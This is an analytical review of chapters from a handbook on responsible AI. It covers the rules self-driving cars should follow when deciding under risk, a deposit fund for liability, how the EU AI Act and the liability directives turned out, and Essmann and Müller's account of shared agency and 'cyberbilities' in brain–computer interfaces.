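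Now suppose a designer has to choose one rule for a hundred such cases. The safe rule saves exactly 100 people. The risky rule saves 150 on average, and does worse than the safe one only if the gamble succeeds 33 times or fewer. Thoma puts the chance of that below 0.5%, and it is actually about 0.04%. The caution that made sense for one rescuer now looks unreasonable, because building it into every machine would almost certainly save fewer people.

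Franklin misstates this point by attributing risk neutrality to both sides. The error may come from misreading the chapter's summary, which says that individual users' machines should be programmed "without risk neutrality, which is common in choices made by humans". The phrase means that humans commonly lack risk neutrality.

The result makes it hard to divide responsibility between users and designers. If cars are as cautious as their owners would be, more people die overall, and it seems unfair to blame the designers for the higher total. If cars are risk-neutral, some owners must accept a gamble they would never have taken. Thoma does not choose between the two. Letting users decide respects reasonable disagreement about risk, while letting designers decide gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make.

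Her argument is vulnerable because she assumes that the hundred cases are independent, like coin tosses. Copies of one program tend to make the same mistakes. If the software fails to account for something about road conditions and the true chance of success is 25%, the risky rule will save about 75 people instead of 100, and repetition makes a bad result more likely. A designer therefore has good reason to worry less about ordinary bad luck, but to be much more careful than any single user about errors that all the machines share.

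The number of cases needed also depends on how good the gamble is. In the 34% version, the risky rule would do worse than the safe one about 46% of the time over a hundred cases, and it would take more than 25,000 cases to bring that down to 1%. Thoma's conclusion holds for a company with a million cars on the road, but a regional rescue service may never handle enough emergencies to make the risky rule almost certain to do better.

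### A deposit against damage

In their chapter on liability, Schmidt and Vöneky propose that companies pay into a fund before they sell a high-risk AI product or service. The work came out of the group's own projects, and in a German version (Vöneky and Schmidt 2021) Vöneky credits both the Saltus group and AI-Trust.

A commission of independent experts would first judge how risky the product is, describe what could go wrong and estimate how likely each case is. It would then set the payment, called regulatory capital, based partly on the company's finances. The company would have to test the product before selling it and collect data on its performance afterwards. The experts would review the sum regularly, perhaps every year. If the product had caused no damage after a reasonable time, for instance five to ten years, the company would get its money back.

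The authors want this in addition to permits and liability law, because they think both fail too often. Companies can get round permits, as the Volkswagen diesel scandal showed, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that can go bankrupt. They explain the second point with a small mathematical model, which is easier to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose a company owns €10 million and can sell one of two products, each with a 5% chance of failing badly. The safer product earns €2 million if it succeeds and causes €12 million of damage if it fails. The riskier one earns €3 million or causes €500 million of damage. Either failure would ruin the company, which can lose only the €10 million it has. It therefore prefers the riskier product, and would do so even if the damage were €5 billion.

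The payment is meant to bring the missing losses back into the calculation. In the model, it depends on the damage a company can be expected to leave unpaid:

- cautious product: 5% × (€12 million − €10 million) = €0.1 million
- risky product: 5% × (€500 million − €10 million) = €24.5 million

To sell the risky product, the company would now need outside investors, who would want to know why the experts had asked for so much. Schmidt and Vöneky see this as an advantage because investors would notice risks that the company itself plays down.

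But the fund would do much less for the victims. The payment is based on average damage, which is far less than a disaster would cause. After the €500 million failure, the deposit and the company's own money would cover €34.5 million, or about 7% of the damage. Other companies' deposits would not help, because the authors keep each company's money separate so that careful firms do not pay for reckless ones. They say the capital could ensure compensation for all damage, but that is true only if the experts demand a deposit close to the worst-case damage, which hardly any small company could afford. No deposit would be large enough for superhuman AI, which the chapter treats as a possible threat to humanity.

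The experts would also need to estimate probabilities for products that nobody has used yet. Under the proposal, when experts disagree, those whose past estimates were better would get more weight. That is sensible for the tenth delivery drone, but there is no record to go by for the first product of its kind. The proposal is still a good way to make companies more careful, but it should not be presented as a guarantee for victims.

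It also shows why the different senses of responsibility need to be kept separate. A fund could pay every victim promptly while nobody at the company admitted a mistake or changed anything. Schmidt and Vöneky's scheme would then have worked as a liability scheme, but Misselhorn's third guideline would still be unmet.

### The EU drafts and what became of them

Several of the legal chapters discuss the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's four risk tiers, from minimal to unacceptable, with duties that grow with the risk. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

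Schmidt and Vöneky objected that the draft Act required no permit for high-risk systems and contained no relevant rules on liability. Both objections also apply to the final Act. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, yet the company that supplies the florist's bank with scoring software may assess for itself whether the software complies.

The handbook's timing was also unlucky because it came out a month before ChatGPT. The EU's draft AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose, which makes little sense for a model that can write a poem or assess a loan. The European Parliament responded by adding separate rules for general-purpose models, with a threshold based on computing power. Schmidt and Vöneky's scheme has a similar weakness, because their experts would have to imagine what could go wrong with a product that has no specific purpose.

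The plans for liability fared worse than the Act. Jan von Hein, a Freiburg lawyer, criticised a European Parliament proposal because he thought its rules on which country's law applies would be a regrettable step backwards. The EU never enacted it. The Commission proposed its own AI liability directive in September 2022 and abandoned it in 2025, when it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised product liability directive of 2024 remains. It treats software as a product, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026.

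Christiane Wendehorst's chapter has therefore aged best. Wendehorst, a lawyer in Vienna, distinguished risks to safety from risks to fundamental rights and pointed out that liability for the second kind was largely unexplored. The new directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an unfair refusal. Schmidt and Vöneky's argument about bankruptcy also still holds, since a right to compensation is worth little if the company has no money.

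The florist would have to turn to data protection or anti-discrimination law. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, a lawyer in Trier, argues in the handbook that anti-discrimination law already contains a right to reasonable inferences, though nobody has yet developed the standards that profiling methods would have to meet. Even that right might not help the florist, because frequent moving is not a protected characteristic. She would probably have to show that the rule against frequent movers especially disadvantages a protected group.

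## Müller and Essmann on action shared with brain–computer interfaces

Müller has long argued that technology changes how people understand themselves. In *Selbst, Welt und Technik* (2013) ("Self, World and Technology"), he examines how this has happened and how it has affected their relationship to the world. In an interview with Auf dem Hövel (2010) for the online magazine *Telepolis*, he said this matters because humans interpret themselves and act on the result, an idea he took from the philosopher Charles Taylor. He argued that people who see themselves as imperfect machines will use drugs and implants more carelessly and start to demand their use.

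Müller does not think people could live without technology. His 2008 article on the philosopher Hans Blumenberg is titled *Natur und Technik als falsche Antithese* ("nature and technology as a false antithesis"). But he worries, following Ernst Cassirer, that technology can crowd out other kinds of experience and reasoning. A technology that gives people more freedom may then take some of it away, for example by standardising what they do.

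In *AI-Supported Brain–Computer Interfaces and the Emergence of 'Cyberbilities'*, their chapter of the Cambridge handbook, Essmann and Müller apply this way of thinking to brain–computer interfaces. They argue that such a device is more than a tool, and they propose a way to judge how it affects its user's life.

### Restoring a broken link

Müller and Essmann start from the standard view of agency, on which intentions cause actions. A woman who wants tea and believes there is a cup in front of her forms the intention to reach for it. The intention commits her to a plan and causes her brain to send signals down the spinal cord to her arm. If an injury has cut the spinal cord, the signals no longer reach her arm, but a brain–computer interface can pick them up in the brain and send them to a robotic arm instead.

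The philosopher Walter Glannon concludes that brain–computer interfaces "do not supplant, but supplement the agent's mental states". The user sets the goal and the device carries out part of the action, which Glannon calls shared control. He adds that the user must experience an arm moved through the device as part of her body, or its movements may not feel like her own. Essmann and Müller call Glannon's position the compensatory view.

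The view is still current. According to MIT's *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in neural devices, a decoder that reads from the brain's motor cortex is "merely restoring a broken wire between intention and action". But the essay's own example, a speech interface from 2023, fits this description badly. A neural network took recordings from 192 channels and estimated which speech sounds the user was trying to make. A language model then turned the estimates into sentences, at 62 words a minute, with almost one word in four wrong. Unlike a wire, this system selects between words. If the signals fit both "pear" and "bear", the language model will tend to pick whichever is likelier in the sentence, which puts users at a disadvantage when they want to say something unusual.

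### Two learners

Essmann and Müller point out that a brain–computer interface records noisy data from a small part of the brain, and that its software has to learn which signals matter. The user, meanwhile, trains for a long time to produce signals the software can use. The two therefore object that an interface does not detect a finished intention the way an ECG detects a heartbeat. Normally the whole central nervous system contributes to a movement, but with an interface a small part of it has to produce the control signals, and the rest adapts. They infer that the device rearranges the chain from intention to movement rather than filling one gap in it.

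Engineers increasingly design for this mutual learning. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a decoder that keeps adjusting to its user using error-related potentials, the brain's response when a person notices a mistake. Accuracy rose by about 20% during a six-hour experiment with ten people. The participants did not have to teach the decoder deliberately, because the response is automatic.

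But none of this refutes the compensatory view. Learning the violin also changes the brain, and nobody concludes that the violin shares in the playing. In *On The Verge of the Hybrid Mind*, Soekadar, Chandler and colleagues make a similar case for treating brain and device as one system, but they concede that the mind has in some ways always been a hybrid of biology, culture and technology. Glannon could accept all these claims about the nervous system and reply that the user still decides what to do.

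A better argument is that a decoder, unlike a violin, adapts to its user while she adapts to it. After a few months, it may be impossible to say which of them caused an improvement. But the autocorrect on a phone also adapts to its owner, so the difference is one of degree and does not depend on a connection to the brain.

Essmann and Mueller are inconsistent about how much they have shown. They say that the compensatory view is "not outright false" and merely has blind spots, but later say that their own concept "directly opposes" it. Their argument supports the first, weaker claim.

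### From movements to goals

The more persuasive part of the chapter draws on the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, who distinguish three dimensions of action. The effective dimension is the power to change something in the world, the regulative dimension is monitoring and controlling the action as it is carried out, and the intentional dimension is setting goals and making plans.

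When people delegate the effective part of an action, they can end up delegating the regulative and intentional parts too. A driver who uses a navigation system to avoid planning a route also gives it some control, because it monitors the traffic and changes the route as she drives. Devices can also influence users' goals, because designers build them for typical purposes and users adapt. Someone whose robotic arm handles cups well but is bad at stroking a cat may well drink more tea and stroke the cat less.

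Rammert's larger example is a holiday flight to Tenerife. The pilot depends on a co-pilot, air traffic controllers, an airline and passengers who buy tickets, and the autopilot does most of the flying. Rammert concludes that the agency is distributed, with people, machines and programs jointly producing the flight. Essmann and Müller say the same about a patient who moves a robotic arm. Surgeons, engineers, the health system and the decoder all contribute to the movement.

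This example confuses what makes an action possible with what carries it out. There would be no flight without passengers, but a sleeping passenger is not flying the plane. The autopilot is more plausibly flying it, because it corrects the course when the wind changes. By that test, the decoder and any software that steers the arm would share in the patient's action, but the ministry that paid for the research would not.

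Müller and Essmann derive the term "hybrid agency" from distributed agency. It covers "human–machine interactions in which agency is distributed across human and neurotechnological elements", where neurotechnology means technology with a direct connection to the brain.

### Getting to the wedding

Essmann and Mueller use the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to judge whether hybrid agency is good for people. This approach measures a person's well-being, or how well her life is going overall, by what she is really able to do and be. A functioning is something she does or is, such as taking the bus to work or being well-nourished. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Cyberbilities are "capabilities that originate from hybrid agency".

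Müller and Essmann give the example of a paraplegic woman who learns to control her wheelchair through a brain–computer interface and can now attend a wedding. Controlling the wheelchair is a skill. The real opportunity to go to the wedding is a capability, and since it comes from hybrid agency, it is a cyberbility. Being there and talking to the other guests is a functioning. She could have the skill without the capability if the registry office had steps and no lift, or the capability without the functioning if she disliked the groom and chose not to go.

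It is less clear why the opportunity needs a new name, since she would also have it if her brother pushed the wheelchair. Müller and Essmann answer that where the opportunity comes from matters, because a device that provides one capability can weaken another without anyone noticing. That is a good reason to examine the device closely, but the existing word "capability" would be enough for that.

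Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, from life and bodily health to control over one's environment. Essmann and Müller add five cyberbilities to these and call their own list tentative and incomplete.

- Autonomy and self-endorsement: the user experiences what she does as voluntary and stands behind it, instead of feeling that something drives or covertly directs her.
- Embodiment and identity: she can identify with what she does through the device. A robotic arm need not feel like her own arm, but she should be able to say "the device and I have acted together".
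- Understandability and life-world: she knows roughly what the device contributes, for instance whether it only carries out her movements or also helps to plan and start them. She does not need to understand the engineering.
- Social embeddedness and social experience: she can meet people and express herself. The authors cite a paralysed man who used a robotic arm to touch his girlfriend's hand for the first time in years.
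- Political engagement and participation: she can vote, campaign, run for office and take part in local communities.

Social and political participation are opportunities in Sen's sense. Embodiment and understandability are closer to design requirements, and the authors mostly word them as things a device should do. Their idea of autonomy has a more serious problem. It rests on how the user experiences her behaviour, so she would count as autonomous even if a device directed her so smoothly that she never noticed. Understandability is therefore probably the most important item on the list, because it gives her a chance to discover that the device is directing her.

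Müller and Essmann add three conditions for responsible development. Availability concerns both who gets a device and what happens to people without one if they must compete for jobs with people who have one. On data protection, they want devices to collect as little as possible and the law to protect a device's data as it protects the patient herself. Trustworthiness includes more than reliability, because a user whose device contributes to her actions has to be able to trust herself as well as the device.

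### Who answers for the spilled coffee

Suppose a paralysed man uses a robotic arm to pass a guest a cup of hot coffee, and the arm spills it on her hand. Distributed agency gives a list of everyone and everything that contributed, but it does not settle who is accountable for the burn. Essmann and Müller do not answer that question.

The law also has trouble here, because it usually understands actions as bodily movements and the man's body did not move. Steinert et al. (2018) propose that the law should count some, but not all, of the events people bring about through an interface as actions. The coffee example suggests that the distinction might depend on what the man wanted. Burning his guest was his action if he wanted to burn her, but not if he wanted to hand her the cup and the decoder misread his brain activity.

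Such misreadings are a known risk. Tiredness, a change of medication or a deteriorating electrode can alter the brain signals, and MIT warns that a decoder may then assign high confidence to a movement the user never intended. A manufacturer that knew this and built in no safeguard should bear most of the responsibility. The man might bear some if the device had warned him and he carried on. So several parties can share an action without sharing the responsibility in the same proportions. It is important to find out afterwards what each contributed, and a log of the decoder's readings and the arm's movements would help.

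The proposal to treat the device as part of the patient could make matters worse if lawmakers extended it beyond data and rights. People are responsible for what their own arms do, but it would be unfair to hold the man responsible in the same way for what software trained by someone else does.

The chapter seems to have attracted little published comment. Franklin's review, *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, gives it one paragraph, under capacity responsibility. Franklin notes that the chapter raises questions about this capacity in people with AI-supported interfaces, but does not try to answer them. The paragraph also gives increased cognitive capacities as an example of a cyberbility, though they are not on the chapter's list.

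### What a user gives up

Essmann and Müller themselves raise the objection that, if well-being is the measure, a device could make someone's life go better while taking away some of her agency, which is valuable in its own right. They reply that "natural" agency is hard to define, since tools and institutions have always influenced what people intend. But they accept that a user may trade one capability for another.

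A robotic hand may take over much of the grasping. Müller and Essmann think this can be acceptable if the hand does broadly what the user wants and she keeps a general sense of agency. A wheelchair that finds its own way to her workplace takes over more, because it also plans the route and makes decisions on the way. She gains an income and independence at home, but loses part of her control. At some point the loss of control becomes too great, for instance when a device seriously influences what its user decides. Müller and Essmann set no threshold, because they consider this a normative matter for ethics, law and politics.

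Müller and Essmann's position is more cautious in the chapter than in the abstract of an earlier talk on the same subject, BrainLinks-BrainTools' *AI-supported Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Emergence of "Cyberbilities"* (2021). The abstract asked whether a trade-off is "net-positive" for well-being, a test that, taken literally, would permit any loss of agency if the gain were large enough. The chapter implies that some losses are unacceptable, which is more plausible but requires a standard for identifying them.

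The reply is also awkward, because the authors first question the idea of natural agency and then describe the wheelchair user as losing it. They could avoid this by comparing the options a person actually has. Someone who would otherwise wait for a carer to push her loses very little by using a self-steering wheelchair, while someone who could steer for herself with a better decoder loses much more.

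How much people mind losing control is partly an empirical question. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robotic arm towards objects with a joystick. Software mixed their commands with its own:

movement = α × software's command + (1 − α) × user's command

At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the software sets the direction. If she pushes left while the software steers straight ahead with equal strength, the arm deviates from her command by about 18 degrees at α = 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75.

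As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but participants felt less in control of it. Some people with a lot of help, however, had near-perfect paths and still felt in control. When participants could set α with a dial, they averaged about 0.5 in 54% of the trials. But the dial started at 0.5, so they may simply have left it alone.

Collier and colleagues warn that their results do not carry over directly to disabled people, who may experience agency differently. But they cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot under manual or fully automatic control. Automatic control took less effort, yet average satisfaction was higher with manual control, which supports the objection that agency matters apart from what it achieves.

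Collier and colleagues suggest using the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement as a running measure of one part of the sense of agency. Engineers could set a limit on this angle, which would provide the missing threshold for movements. This would not work for goals, because if a device had influenced what its user wanted, her commands and the device's would agree perfectly.

### What interfaces can do now

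In 2022 Essmann and Mueller still called an interface with more complex AI "a science fiction example at the moment". Engineers at UCLA have since built one. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable system in which an AI "co-pilot" infers what the user is trying to do and helps them do it. According to the study's abstract, which Special Education Today reprints, a participant with paralysis had a 3.9 times higher hit rate with a cursor when the co-pilot helped. The participant also used a robotic arm to move blocks to random places, which they could not do without the co-pilot.

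This is a clear case of shared action, and a co-pilot that has to infer its user's goal reaches well into the regulative dimension. But Müller and Essmann expected the technology to be highly invasive and thought it special because it is "wired" into the brain, whereas the UCLA system needs no surgery. Its signals are presumably weaker than an implant's, which would explain why the software has to do so much. *Independent Mobility Achieved through a Wireless Brain-Machine Interface* (2016) had already noted in its introduction that some EEG-controlled wheelchairs needed a great deal of machine intelligence to steer, so the self-steering wheelchair was not far-fetched even when the chapter appeared.

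A closer connection to the brain may therefore leave the user with more control. UC Davis describes a robotic arm that decodes people's intended movements for weeks without recalibration, and says its developers plan to test it in a home. If implants become good enough, the compensatory view could fit them better than it fits a wearable device with a co-pilot.

Lee, one of the researchers behind the system, said in the Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) that such a system could restore "a level of autonomy" to paralysed people, meaning that they could do daily tasks without a carer. Essmann and Mueller use "autonomy" to mean that people endorse what they do. A co-pilot could give its users autonomy in Lee's sense and still guess wrong about what they want to eat.

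Müller and Essmann's most serious worry was that a device might affect how its user forms intentions, and the UCLA results do not show that. Deep brain stimulators fit the worry better because they act on the brain as well as reading from it. MIT reports that stimulators for depression already adjust circuits involved in mood in real time. A patient whose mood lifts may well want different things from before, and that is partly the purpose of the treatment. Müller and Essmann concentrated on artificial limbs because they are a clear case, but stimulators would have been better evidence for their claims about intentions.
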